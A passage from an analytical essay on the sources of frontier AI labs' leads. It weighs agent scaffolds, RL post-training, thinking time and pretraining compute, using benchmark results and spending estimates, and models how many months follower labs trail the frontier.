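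Those percentages probably understate how much scaffolds matter to the lead. The leaderboards include both weak and strong models, some released years apart, and such large differences between models make every other cause look small. The model's share would be lower if the comparison included only the few best models from a single month.

### Results that favour scaffolds

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard covers web browsing, science and customer service as well as software, and scaffolds seem to matter more there. *Just a Wrapper?*, by Gundlach, Brown and colleagues, used its data to compare scores with cost. In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the accuracy of a general one at about a hundredth of the price. Scaffolds also explained more of the variation in performance than models did.

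This contradicts Bulut's result less than it seems to. Gundlach and colleagues accounted for cost before comparing models with scaffolds. Stronger models usually cost more, so the cost term had already absorbed part of the difference between models. They also compared the specialised scaffolds with a single general-purpose one, which makes the model write Python code for every action. If that scaffold suited a task poorly, the specialised ones would look very good.

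On CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of published research from its code and data, the better scaffold depended on the model. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 scored about 44 points higher with Codex than with CORE-Agent, a scaffold written for this benchmark. Claude Opus 4.6 solved every task with CORE-Agent and 92.3% with Claude Code, a difference of about three tasks.

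Model rankings can also change with the scaffold. On a web-browsing test called Online Mind2Web, Kapoor and colleagues found that Claude models did better in one scaffold and OpenAI's models did better in another. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) put the agreement between scaffolds on that test at 0.15, where 1 means identical rankings, but the uncertainty range was wide, from almost zero to 0.58.

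These results suggest that an unsuitable scaffold can ruin a model's score, while several suitable ones give similar scores. A follower therefore needs an adequate scaffold for each kind of task, but gains little from matching the leader's exactly. The evidence for this is strongest in software, which has the best-controlled tests.

### Models trained inside one scaffold

A scaffold can have a lasting effect on a model trained inside it. Thangarajah, Chen and Hassan (2026), in *DCAS*, tested open models that their developers had fine-tuned on records of agents working in OpenHands, a popular open scaffold. The table gives SWE-bench Verified scores for two of these models and the models they started from.

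| Model | OpenHands | Claude Code | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 29.0 | 23.2 | 18.4 | 8.0 |
| SWE-Lego, trained from it | 52.6 | 44.2 | 8.4 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 25.2 | 26.8 | 27.6 | 14.0 |
| Nebius, trained from it | 49.7 | 46.0 | 35.8 | 20.4 |

The Nebius model scored 29 points lower with mini-SWE-agent than with OpenHands. Thangarajah and colleagues note that the original models' scores vary much less between scaffolds, and conclude that training had made the new models dependent on the conventions of one scaffold.

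The results are more mixed when measured as gains over the original model. Training added 24.5 points to the Nebius model in OpenHands but only 6.4 in mini-SWE-agent, so most of the benefit did depend on the scaffold. But SWE-Lego gained 23.6 points in OpenHands and 29.6 in mini-SWE-agent, which it hadn't trained in. In OpenCode it scored 10 points lower than before training because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls, a failure that is serious for users but comes from syntax rather than ability.

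Gundlach and colleagues speculate that this kind of joint development could concentrate the industry, because Anthropic can both train Claude inside Claude Code and adjust Claude Code to suit Claude, while an outsider can do only one of the two. The evidence on Claude so far suggests the effect is small. On Liu and Han's larger set of tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored only about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other harnesses, and no higher on the hard tasks. Liu and Han also tested Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code without its editing tools, without its command line, and in a year-old version. Each change moved the score by at most one task out of 45.

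OpenAI's models may depend more on their harness, judging by the gaps for GPT-5.4 on CORE-Bench and GPT-5.3 Codex in Cursor's tests. Nobody has yet tested them in a comparison with reruns like Liu and Han's.

Training can also teach a model to do work that a scaffold would otherwise handle. Many scaffolds use a separate prompt to summarize long conversations, but Cursor trained Composer 2 to write its own summaries as part of RL. The company reports that this consistently produced fewer errors than the separate prompt and used far fewer tokens. A rival that copied Cursor's harness wouldn't get this skill, because it is in the weights. Under the definitions used here, it is a product of post-training, even though a user would see it as a software feature.

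### Ord's split between training and thinking time

RL for reasoning raises a similar problem, because it changes the weights and also makes the model write much more. Ord (2025), in *How Well Does RL Scale?*, argues that most of the benefit comes from the extra writing. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, had published a way of separating the two effects a few weeks earlier. It uses Epoch AI's data on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the first reasoning models:

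1. Plot the model's score at several lengths of reasoning, with the number of tokens on a logarithmic scale. The points lie close to a straight line.
2. Add the model before reasoning training. Ord, like Epoch, assumed that this was Claude 3.5 Sonnet in its October 2024 version.
3. Measure how far that point falls below the line. This distance is the gain from RL when both models write the same amount. The rest of the improvement comes from moving up the line by thinking for longer.

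| Benchmark | Gain from RL at equal length | Gain from longer reasoning | Longer reasoning's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

Epoch's roughly equal split relied on running Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off. Even in that mode, the model wrote about twice as much as its predecessor, a flaw that Epoch had acknowledged and that Ord's method corrects for. The straight line is an approximation, since no score can pass 100%, but Ord found that an S-shaped curve gives a similar answer.

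Claude 3.5 Sonnet had already been post-trained as a chat model, so the small gains in the second column measure only the step from chat model to reasoning model, not all of post-training.

The main objection is that RL is what makes long reasoning productive. On MATH, RL adds 6 points at the original length and 34 when combined with long reasoning. The figures don't include a score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet writing up to 30 times as much without the new training. If it gained nothing from the extra length, RL would get 18% of the credit when added first and 100% when added last, the same ambiguity as in the invented example of two labs. If it gained a lot, Ord's split would be more accurate.

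Ord accepts that RL "unlocked" longer reasoning and calls this perhaps its most important legacy for language models, so the disagreement is mostly about how to assign credit. The split is more useful for understanding costs. A company pays for the training once and gets the first 6 points without the model generating any more text. The other 28 come from longer reasoning, which the company pays for every time someone asks a question.

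DeepSeek taught Qwen models to reason at length with supervised fine-tuning alone, so a follower can cheaply train its own models to do the same, though fine-tuning doesn't provide the computing power needed to run them that way.

### Trading RL for thinking time

Ord's later essay estimates how much extra inference compute gives the same gain as a given increase in RL compute. In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the AIME score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in RL compute raised it from about 33% to 66%. RL compute therefore had to grow by about twice as many factors of ten for the same gain, so ten times as much RL compute helps about as much as roughly three times as many reasoning tokens. OpenAI's next model, o3, fits this estimate. It was trained with about ten times as much RL compute as o1, and o1 needed about three times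 as many tokens to match it, though other improvements in o3 could explain part of that difference.

Even at this rate, scaling up RL was worthwhile while it used little compute. If a lab raises its RL compute from 1% to 10% of its pretraining compute, its total training compute rises once, by about 9%, and every later answer is as good as one the earlier model would give with three times as much reasoning. But when RL already uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord expected the gains that required little extra compute to end soon after GPT-5, and thought labs might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

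That pessimism now looks mistaken, because the frontier has moved faster since then, as Claude's ECI scores show. Bigger pretraining runs, better RL methods and more thinking time could all have contributed, so the exchange rate may still be about right. One commenter who largely accepted Ord's split had already disputed the premise that pretraining had stalled. The commenter argued that GPT-4.5 used closer to 10 than 100 times as much compute as GPT-4, so its modest improvement did not show that scaling had ended.

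### Which parts belong to the lead

Scaffolds probably contribute little to the lead in software engineering, so a leak like Claude Code's gives away little of it. In Dan and colleagues' tests, Kimi K3 solved 97.5% of the tasks in mini-SWE-agent, which anyone can download, compared with 99.4% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code and 96.9% for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. On the 51 hardest tasks, K3 solved 88.2% and Opus 5 solved 98.0%, but Liu and Han's results give no reason to expect that running K3 in Claude Code would close that gap.

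Inference compute is a more durable advantage because it depends on chips. On the AIME curve in Ord's example, each tenfold increase in thinking adds about 30 points, and a threefold increase adds about 14. A lab with three times as many chips as its rival could give the same number of users three times as much thinking. The benefit would be smaller on tests where the curve is flatter, and smaller still if the lab used its extra chips to serve more customers.

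Benchmark scores tend not to show this advantage. A test has at most a few thousand questions, so even a lab that is short of chips can run its model at the highest setting. Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, generated almost twice as many tokens as the median comparable model in Artificial Analysis' tests. Giving millions of customers the same amount of thinking is much more expensive, so a follower can match the leader's published score and still be unable to offer that performance widely.

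## Compute budgets and benchmark records across many models

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 that August. GPT-5 was better at many useful tasks, such as coding and search, yet Epoch AI thinks it very likely took less compute to train than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before. The comparison between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 is the main evidence for the popular claim that pretraining scale no longer decides which lab leads.

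### GPT-4.5 and GPT-5

OpenAI doesn't publish its training compute, so outsiders have to estimate it. Epoch AI puts GPT-4.5's training at 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, about 40% of its top speed, the totals would be:

- Low: 40,000 chips × 90 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP
- High: 100,000 chips × 165 days × 86,400 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 5.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP

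Epoch's speculative figure for GPT-5 is 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 took somewhere between two and nine times as much.

According to Epoch, most labs used 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training until about September 2024, when reasoning training made extra post-training at least as useful as the same proportional increase in pretraining. Labs scaled up post-training first because tripling a stage that takes 1% of the budget adds little to the total. In Epoch's illustrative example, a lab that would once have spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could reach the same overall performance with $20 million and $2 million.

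OpenAI could in principle have given GPT-4.5 the same reasoning training. Epoch thinks OpenAI lacked the time, experiments and training tasks for such a large model, at a time when Anthropic was ahead in coding. Hardware may have been another obstacle. A commenter on *How to Update If Pre-Training is Dead* guessed that GPT-4.5 had about 7 trillion parameters. The eight-chip servers then in use had 1.5 terabytes of memory, which suited long reasoning on models of 1 to 3 trillion parameters. Nvidia's newer racks have 13.7 terabytes of memory, enough to hold all of GPT-4.5, but they were only starting to arrive.

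GPT-4.5 therefore had a strong base and weak post-training, while GPT-5 had a smaller training budget and strong post-training. These match the two mixed cells in the table of invented labs. The comparison suggests that OpenAI's new post-training mattered more than a two- to ninefold difference in compute. It doesn't show how much the extra compute helped, because nobody outside OpenAI has seen GPT-4.5's base with GPT-5's post-training.

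SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* reports that OpenAI used one base model, GPT-4o, for o1, o3 and GPT-5. If so, post-training and thinking time raised OpenAI's ECI score from 142.7 to 150 in eight months. That is about 11 points a year, a little below the frontier's average of 14. OpenAI has not published which base model each one used, and it may have continued pretraining GPT-4o between releases. SemiAnalysis also reports that OpenAI has since fixed problems with its pretraining, which implies that the pause in new base models was partly involuntary.

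### How much compute goes to RL

Epoch estimates that GPT-5's RL used 10% to 200% as much compute as its pretraining. RL would then account for 9% to 67% of the two stages' combined compute.

Post-training's share of compute was rising in 2025. Epoch cites an estimate that compute for reasoning post-training was growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, if RL compute was 1% of pretraining compute in September 2024, it would have equalled pretraining compute by May 2025. But in June 2025, Patel and Kourabi (2025) wrote in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that labs were still spending little on RL compared with pretraining. Either RL compute grew more slowly than estimated or it started far below 1%.

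Chinese companies publish more. DeepSeek's post-training budget for V3.2 exceeded 10% of the pretraining cost. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) gives the cost of RL in dollars, $2.6 million for the larger Pro model and $0.9 million for the smaller Flash. It also gives enough detail to estimate the cost of pretraining:

- Pro: 6 × 42 billion active parameters × 30 trillion tokens ≈ 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP
- Flash: 6 × 15 billion active parameters × 48 trillion tokens ≈ 4.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

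Pretraining would have cost about $17 million for Pro and $10 million for Flash, assuming Nvidia H800 chips running at a quarter of their top speed and costing $2 an hour. On those assumptions, RL would have cost about 15% as much as pretraining for Pro and 9% as much for Flash. Other plausible speeds and prices would put Pro's figure between 6% and 29%.

| Model | Stage counted | Relative to pretraining |
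|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, January 2025 | RL | About 18% (FLOP) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | RL | 10–200% (compute) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, late 2025 | All post-training | Over 10% (cost) |
| Composer 2.5, May 2026 | RL and continued pretraining by Cursor | About 570% (compute) |
| MiMo-V2.6 Flash, October 2026 | RL | About 9% (cost) |
| MiMo-V2.6 Pro, October 2026 | RL | About 15% (cost) |

The rows don't measure quite the same thing. Generating attempts during RL uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so RL's share of the cost is usually larger than its share of the FLOP. In Xiaomi's run for Pro, generating the attempts took 43.8% of the cost, grading them took 12.7%, and updating the model took 43.5%.

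*An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) gives a theoretical argument that RL won't take over the budget. In its simplified mathematical model, the best division of compute between pretraining, SFT and RL gives pretraining the largest share. RL's share rises with the total budget at first and then falls, whereas in Shen and colleagues' chess experiments it kept rising over the range tested.

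Xiaomi's two models also form a small grid like the one in chess, but at a much larger scale. The scores are from the DeepSWE software test.

| | Before RL | After RL |
|---|---|---|
| **Flash** | 48.7 | 65.7 |
| **Pro** | 58.4 | 72.6 |

RL costing less than $1 million raised Flash's score well above Pro's starting score. It added 17.0 points to Flash and 14.2 to Pro, equal to 71% and 59% of the 23.9-point difference between Flash before RL and Pro after it. The gap between the two models shrank from 9.7 points to 6.9, even though nearly three times as much was spent on Pro's RL. In chess, by contrast, the stronger base model gained more.

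These shares favor RL because they compare a full RL run with a less than twofold increase in pretraining compute. Xiaomi had also trained both models on records of agents performing tasks before RL began.

### The research behind the final run

Nearly all of these figures count only the run that produced the released model. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares spending on final runs with total spending on R&D compute at two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai. The comparison was possible because both companies disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest of the R&D compute spending goes to experiments, synthetic data and models that are never released.

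| Company | R&D compute spending | Share on final runs | Other R&D compute per $1 of final training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $9.40 |
| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $7.10 |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $3.40 |

A company that follows the frontier should need fewer experiments, because it can see which ideas have worked. MiniMax's figure fits that, as would the distillation that Anthropic alleges, but Z.ai's figure is close to OpenAI's. The difference may not mean much, since about 40% of MiniMax's training spending went to a video model, Hailuo 02. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, although that is too low because the total still includes research on Hailuo.

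The disclosures don't separate experiments on pretraining from experiments on post-training, so they don't directly show how much of the lead comes from each. OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on compute for research other than its final runs, and a rival that obtained the results could avoid much of that spending. Experiments often leave chips idle, so final runs probably made up a larger share of the actual computation than of the spending.

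### Ord's argument about information

In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord gives a reason to expect RL to have narrower effects than pretraining. He compares how much information a model can learn from each token it processes in RL and in pretraining.

One bit is the information in the result of a fair coin toss. Picking one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Some tokens are much more common than others, which brings the average down to about 11. A partly trained model can also guess a good deal from the preceding text, so for most of pretraining the next token supplies only about 3 new bits. Ord checks this against GPT-4, whose weights could hold roughly 3 × 10¹³ bits and which trained on roughly 10¹³ tokens, or 3 bits per token.

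In RL with a pass-or-fail reward, the model learns one fact per attempt. If it succeeds with probability p, the information in the result is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A pass-or-fail result supplies the most information, 1 bit, when the model's probability of success, p, is 50%. It supplies 0.47 bits when p is 90% and only 0.08 when p is 99%, because success is then expected. An early reasoning model might write 10,000 tokens per attempt, so it learns at most 0.0001 bits per token, 30,000 times less than in pretraining. An agent that writes a million tokens per attempt learns at most a millionth of a bit per token, 3 million times less than in pretraining.

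Xiaomi's figures allow the same calculation for a real run. Each step used about 25,000 attempts, each 110,000 to 150,000 tokens long. If the rewards were only pass or fail, each token would supply 330,000 to 450,000 times less information than a token in pretraining. Yet this training raised Pro's score by 14 points for about 15% of the cost of pretraining, so the amount of information poorly predicts the gain on a benchmark.

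Ord anticipates this objection. A bit about whether an answer worked is nearly always useful, whereas much of what a model learns in pretraining has little value, such as the exact wording of a hasty forum comment. RL also doesn't have to create the whole skill. If a base model already has a thousand ways to approach a problem, identifying the best one takes only about 10 bits. This fits Lambert's elicitation account.

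Developers are also finding ways to get more information from each attempt. Xiaomi discards any group of attempts that all passed or all failed, since comparing them would teach the model nothing, and has a grader compare the successful solutions with one another. Cursor's inserted hints and the token-by-token ratings from a teacher model supply far more than one bit per attempt. Ord allows for such methods, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a finer-grained score.

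Ord's main prediction is that as RL takes a larger part in training, models will score highly on whatever labs train for but gain fewer unplanned abilities elsewhere. Game-playing systems trained with RL became superhuman at one game and often got worse at others, while pretraining taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen. If Ord is right, a lead that came from RL would be uneven across subjects. R1 shows this pattern against o1, matching it in mathematics but falling far behind on obscure facts.

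Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) replies to Ord's exchange rate between RL compute and thinking time. Epoch points out that the rate comes from a few points on OpenAI's charts, whose horizontal axes have no numbers. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, an improved RL method gained more than twice as much per tenfold increase in compute as a common older one.

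Epoch also disputes that long reasoning will stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath. GPT-5.2 needed 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. Epoch roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. But it agrees with Ord that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by making longer outputs productive, and its reply doesn't address the prediction about breadth.

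### Thousands of models on one curve

Another approach is to collect many models and measure how closely their scores follow pretraining compute. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes this approach on six benchmarks, using about 5,000 existing evaluations and more than 2,000 new ones. Most of the models were open-weight, and many were different post-trained versions of the same base model.

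An average would be misleading here, because many people who fine-tune open models do it badly. The researchers instead estimated a high quantile, the score that 98% of models with a given amount of pretraining compute fail to exceed. It approximates what good post-training can get out of a base of that size. They fitted an S-shaped curve:

q(C) = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + β log₁₀ C)))

C is the base model's pretraining compute, y₀ is the floor, y₀ + L is the ceiling, and a and β set the position and steepness of the rise. At 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of Kimi K2's pretraining compute, the curve gives 83% on an instruction-following test, 54% on the hardest MATH problems and 42% on GPQA.

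More pretraining compute often went with a lower score among base models, but the best attainable score among post-trained models rose much more consistently with compute. Zhang and colleagues conclude that compute predicts a model's potential better than the base model's test results do. Cursor apparently reasoned similarly when it ignored agent benchmarks in choosing a base model.

Part of this contrast probably comes from the method. The upper curve uses the best of many post-training attempts, which smooths out bad luck, while each base model is a single case. The formula also prevents the fitted curve from falling. Better evidence comes from a separate count, in which more compute went with a lower score less often after post-training.

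Post-training helped much more on MATH and instruction following, where base models scored far below the best post-trained models, than on MMLU-Pro, a knowledge-heavy test where they already scored close to them. On four of the six benchmarks, a curve fitted to one period also predicted the next period's best scores, with coverage errors within 2 percentage points. So on those four, newer recipes didn't get much more out of the same pretraining compute.

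Mathematics was the main exception, as its curve kept rising. Zhang and colleagues estimate that, among the latest models, one with 13 billion parameters can reach 94% on the hardest MATH problems but only 52% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 3% and 15% among the earliest models in the data. Post-training can't explain all of that rise, because the estimates hold the number of parameters fixed but not the compute, and developers now pretrain small models on far more text and distil larger ones into them.

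When the researchers tested newer models on MATH, the best scores had improved mainly among models with a lot of pretraining compute. New methods seem to have helped large base models more than small ones, as in the chess experiments. The researchers also looked for a few underlying abilities that could explain the scores on all six tests. Only the most important one clearly rose with pretraining compute, as one would expect if Ord is right that pretraining brings broad improvement.

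### Why records across labs mislead

Companies that pretrain more also tend to have more researchers, more chips for experiments and larger RL runs. Suppose that each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds b points to a model's score, and that labs with ten times the compute also have post-training worth d more points. Someone who plots scores against pretraining compute will find a slope of

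b + d

If b is 8 and d is 5, pretraining seems to add 13 points per tenfold increase, but 5 of them come from post-training. A measure of each lab's post-training quality could correct for this, but none exists. Pretraining and post-training are hard to separate in Anthropic's case, for example. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the company's spending on compute and infrastructure reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in all of 2023, and was growing faster than OpenAI's. Anthropic's models also led the ECI that November. The spending covered pretraining, RL, experiments and serving customers, so it isn't evidence for either explanation.

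Comparing only the few leading models can instead understate the effect of compute. A model can reach the frontier through scale or through a good recipe, and models that lack both don't appear on the list. Suppose one lab gains 8 points from ten times the compute and another gains 8 from better post-training. Their models score the same, so comparing them would suggest that the extra compute did nothing. Epoch notes that most leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, while the largest runs were growing about fivefold a year. That could mean scale had stopped helping, or that the labs with the largest runs had worse recipes.

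Zhang and colleagues' data reduce the first problem because many independent developers post-train the same open base models. Some of the problem remains, because developers often start from the original company's finished chat model, and the companies with the largest base models may also choose better pretraining data.

Studies that divide progress over time have a similar problem. Ho and colleagues estimate a threefold yearly gain from pretraining algorithms, and Anthropic informally estimates the same for post-training. Multiplied together, these give a ninefold gain, close to Epoch's central estimate of tenfold for all training improvements. At face value, the figures suggest that the two stages contribute equally, but the pretraining estimate mostly describes the years before reasoning models.

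Even progress in pretraining algorithms is hard to separate from scale. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a factor of 2,700. The remaining factor of about 2.6 is the part of the gain that did not depend on how much compute a developer had.

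### Grok 4, Kimi K3 and Gemini 4 Argon

Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, is the standard example of a model that had a large training budget but didn't take the lead. Epoch estimates that it cost about $500 million to train, slightly more than GPT-4.5. The Transformer article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but that assessors didn't find it markedly better than smaller models like GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Andrew Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thought xAI had tried "to brute force their way to a result", since spending money is easier than improving algorithms.

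That is good evidence that a large budget isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that post-training in particular matters, because the missing algorithms could have been in pretraining, and the $500 million figure for xAI doesn't separate pretraining compute from post-training compute.

Moonshot AI already had strong RL and gained ground after building a much larger base for Kimi K3, with more than three times as many active parameters as K2. This seems to support scale as the explanation, though no published comparison separates it from two other changes. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that Moonshot also made pretraining about 2.5 times as efficient as K2's, and it scaled up RL for long agent tasks at the same time.

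*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* cites outside estimates that GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 have around 3 trillion parameters, about the same as K3. Yet K3 scored below the older GPT-5.4 Pro on the ECI. If the estimates are right, the gap came from training data, pretraining compute or post-training rather than parameter count. The article also reports a rumour that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters and suggests that Anthropic distilled the smaller Claude Fable 5 from it. If so, some of Claude's lead would come from scale, even though customers use a smaller model.

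Gemini 4 Argon, from September 2026, is the clearest case of a lab crediting its progress to resources. In the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), Google DeepMind attributed the model's above-trend capability to more compute and organisational investment. The statement doesn't include pretraining's share of the compute, and organisational investment could improve either pretraining or post-training.

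Outside tests give some idea of how much pretraining scale and post-training each contribute. According to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), Argon scored 53 on the company's Intelligence Index, against 30 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Google's previous model above its cheaper Flash class. Gemini 3.8 Flash had already reached 41, so Google made 11 of the 23 points of progress without a new model in the larger class. The step from Flash to Argon accounts for at most the other 12, and it includes any newer post-training as well as any difference in size. Argon also wrote 62,000 tokens per task, while GPT-6 Astra wrote 27,000 for the same score, so some of Argon's score came from longer thinking.

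### The decoupling claim

Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that post-training, thinking time and systems built from several components have "decoupled" frontier capability from pretraining scale. Grogan takes GPT-5 as proof that a lab no longer needs a massive pretraining budget to reach the frontier, and thinks it hardly matters whether later models return to larger runs.

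GPT-5 shows that ranking models by training compute no longer ranks them by capability, but it doesn't show that a small budget is enough to reach the frontier. By Epoch's estimates, GPT-5 took about 20 times as much compute as Kimi K2's pretraining. Grogan also relies on a figure of under $6 million for training DeepSeek-R1, which excludes experiments and failed runs.

OpenAI's choice also had practical, possibly temporary causes. Continuing the old pattern would have required about 10²⁷ FLOP for GPT-5. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch, told Transformer that such a run needs at least 200,000 chips and probably more. OpenAI had about 500,000 at the start of 2025 and needed many of them to serve customers and run experiments. Josh You didn't expect a new pretraining run of that size before 2027. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, said that pretraining was only on hold until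 the easy gains from reasoning ran out.

The disappointment with GPT-4.5 is weak evidence about much larger runs. The commenter who estimated its size argued that it used only about three times as much compute as some of the newer models that made it look weak. If scores rise with the logarithm of compute, a threefold increase brings less than half the gain of a tenfold one, and better post-training in the newer models could easily hide that gain. The commenter expected the systems of 2028 to 2030 to allow at least 120 times GPT-4.5's compute.

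Moonshot's decision to build a larger base also counts against the strong claim, as Cursor's did.

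## What the evidence implies for how fast capabilities spread

Moonshot and Cursor both had strong post-training and still moved to larger base models, so a follower seems to need compute as well as a training recipe. Its lag behind the frontier depends on how long it takes to get each and how much work it can skip by copying. A simple model of these three factors can roughly estimate how efficient followers must already be to stay as close to the frontier as they do.

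### A model of the lag

Suppose a lab always has a tenth of the leader's training compute, and the leader's compute grows fivefold a year, the rate given in Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. If capability depended on compute alone, the follower would reach the leader's present level after

log 10 / log 5 = 1.43 years, or about 17 months

Growth of four- to sixfold a year, Epoch AI's 90% range, would give 15 to 20 months.

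Better algorithms shorten the lag, because the follower can do more with the compute it has. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* compares estimates of this improvement from Epoch, Dario Amodei, and Gundlach and colleagues, all about three- or fourfold a year. If the follower gets a threefold yearly improvement as soon as the leader does, growth in compute and algorithms together is 15-fold a year. The lag is then log 10 / log 15 years, or about 10 months.

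In practice the follower learns of improvements late, but it can also save compute by copying. With both included, the formula is

lag in years = (log k + r × log a − log s) / (log g + log a)

Here k is the leader's compute divided by the follower's, g is the yearly growth in compute, and a is the yearly gain from better algorithms. The follower learns those algorithms r years late, and copying reduces the compute it needs by a factor of s.

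DeepSeek released R1 four months after OpenAI previewed o1, so four months is a reasonable value for r. The example below sets s to 3, the low end of the several-fold saving that Epoch attributes to distillation.

| Part of the lag | Assumption | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering compute | A tenth of the leader's; total progress of 15-fold a year | 10.2 |
| Learning the recipe | Four months late | + 1.6 |
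| Copying | A third of the compute is enough | − 4.9 |
| Total | | About 7 |

The four-month delay adds only 1.6 months because it affects algorithms and not compute. It makes the leader 1.4 times as efficient as the follower, a gap the follower closes quickly when it is improving 15-fold a year.

The model's seven-month lag matches the average Epoch AI found for Chinese models since 2023. This is only weak support for the model, because five of its numbers can be adjusted to fit this one result.

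The model also depends on the compute gap staying the same. In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap between American and Chinese labs was roughly constant, though it had little data on total budgets. The tenfold figure comes from company spending. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. The gap between two particular models can be quite different. More compute also doesn't reliably produce a more capable model. In Epoch AI's data, Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and scored 147 on the ECI, while GPT-5 scored 150 a month later with less than a seventh of the compute.

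### The advantage followers must have

The formula can also be run backwards, from an observed lag to the efficiency advantage that would explain it. Ignoring the delay in learning the recipe,

s = 10 / (g × a)^(lag in years)

If progress multiplies effective compute by 15 each year, a follower seven months behind has 4.9 times less effective compute than the leader (15^(7/12)). Its actual compute is 10 times smaller, so it must be using that compute about twice as efficiently. The table repeats this calculation for the seven-month lag of Chinese models and the four-month lag that Epoch AI found for open-weight models in 2026.

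| Yearly progress shared by both labs | Lag without any advantage | Advantage if the lag is 7 months | Advantage if the lag is 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute 5× | 17 months | 3.9× | 5.8× |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 3× | 10 months | 2.1× | 4.1× |
| Compute 5×, algorithms 10× | 7 months | None | 2.7× |

The exact growth rate of compute makes little difference. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts it at four- to fivefold a year. At the midpoint, 4.5, the lags in the first two rows are 18 and 11 months, and the advantages are about 4 to 6 times and 2 to 4 times.

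The rate of algorithmic progress matters much more. The last row uses Epoch's central estimate for all training improvements together, which is tenfold a year. If followers got all of those improvements immediately, they would trail by seven months without any special efficiency. They almost certainly get them late, so they probably do have some efficiency advantage. But inferring a large advantage from the short lag depends on the rate of progress, which Epoch can only place between twofold and fiftyfold a year.

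A single pair of models suggests a somewhat larger advantage. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 on the ECI, two points lower, using about one-eleventh of the compute. Shared progress of threefold a year would explain a factor of 1.7 of that compute gap, leaving a factor of nearly 7. Converting the two-point difference into compute at the frontier's usual pace reduces the remaining gap to nearly 5. However, GPT-5's compute is a speculative estimate, and K2.5's score has a 90% range of about 145 to 155.

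Another approach is to measure followers' progress directly. MIRI distinguishes catch-up progress, the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a level someone has already reached, from progress at the frontier. Catch-up may be faster, since the follower knows the goal is possible and can train on the leader's outputs. Overall, MIRI expects the compute needed to fall 20-fold a year, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold. If compute also grows fivefold a year, a lab with a tenth of the leader's compute would be six months behind, with a range of four to 12 months.

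The six-month estimate fits the observations well, partly because it was derived from followers' models. A commenter on MIRI's analysis objected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B had used a great deal of compute inefficiently, which made later models look better than they were. Removing both models left the median result at 16-fold a year and lowered the weighted average from about 60-fold to 44-fold. The more serious problem is that the results ranged from twofold to about 30,000-fold, depending on the capability level.

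### Three ways to make up for less compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could compete. It considered whether they might do so by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, or using the leaders' models. Any of these closes the gap only if it helps the smaller lab more than the leaders, so if both become three times as efficient, the gap is still tenfold.

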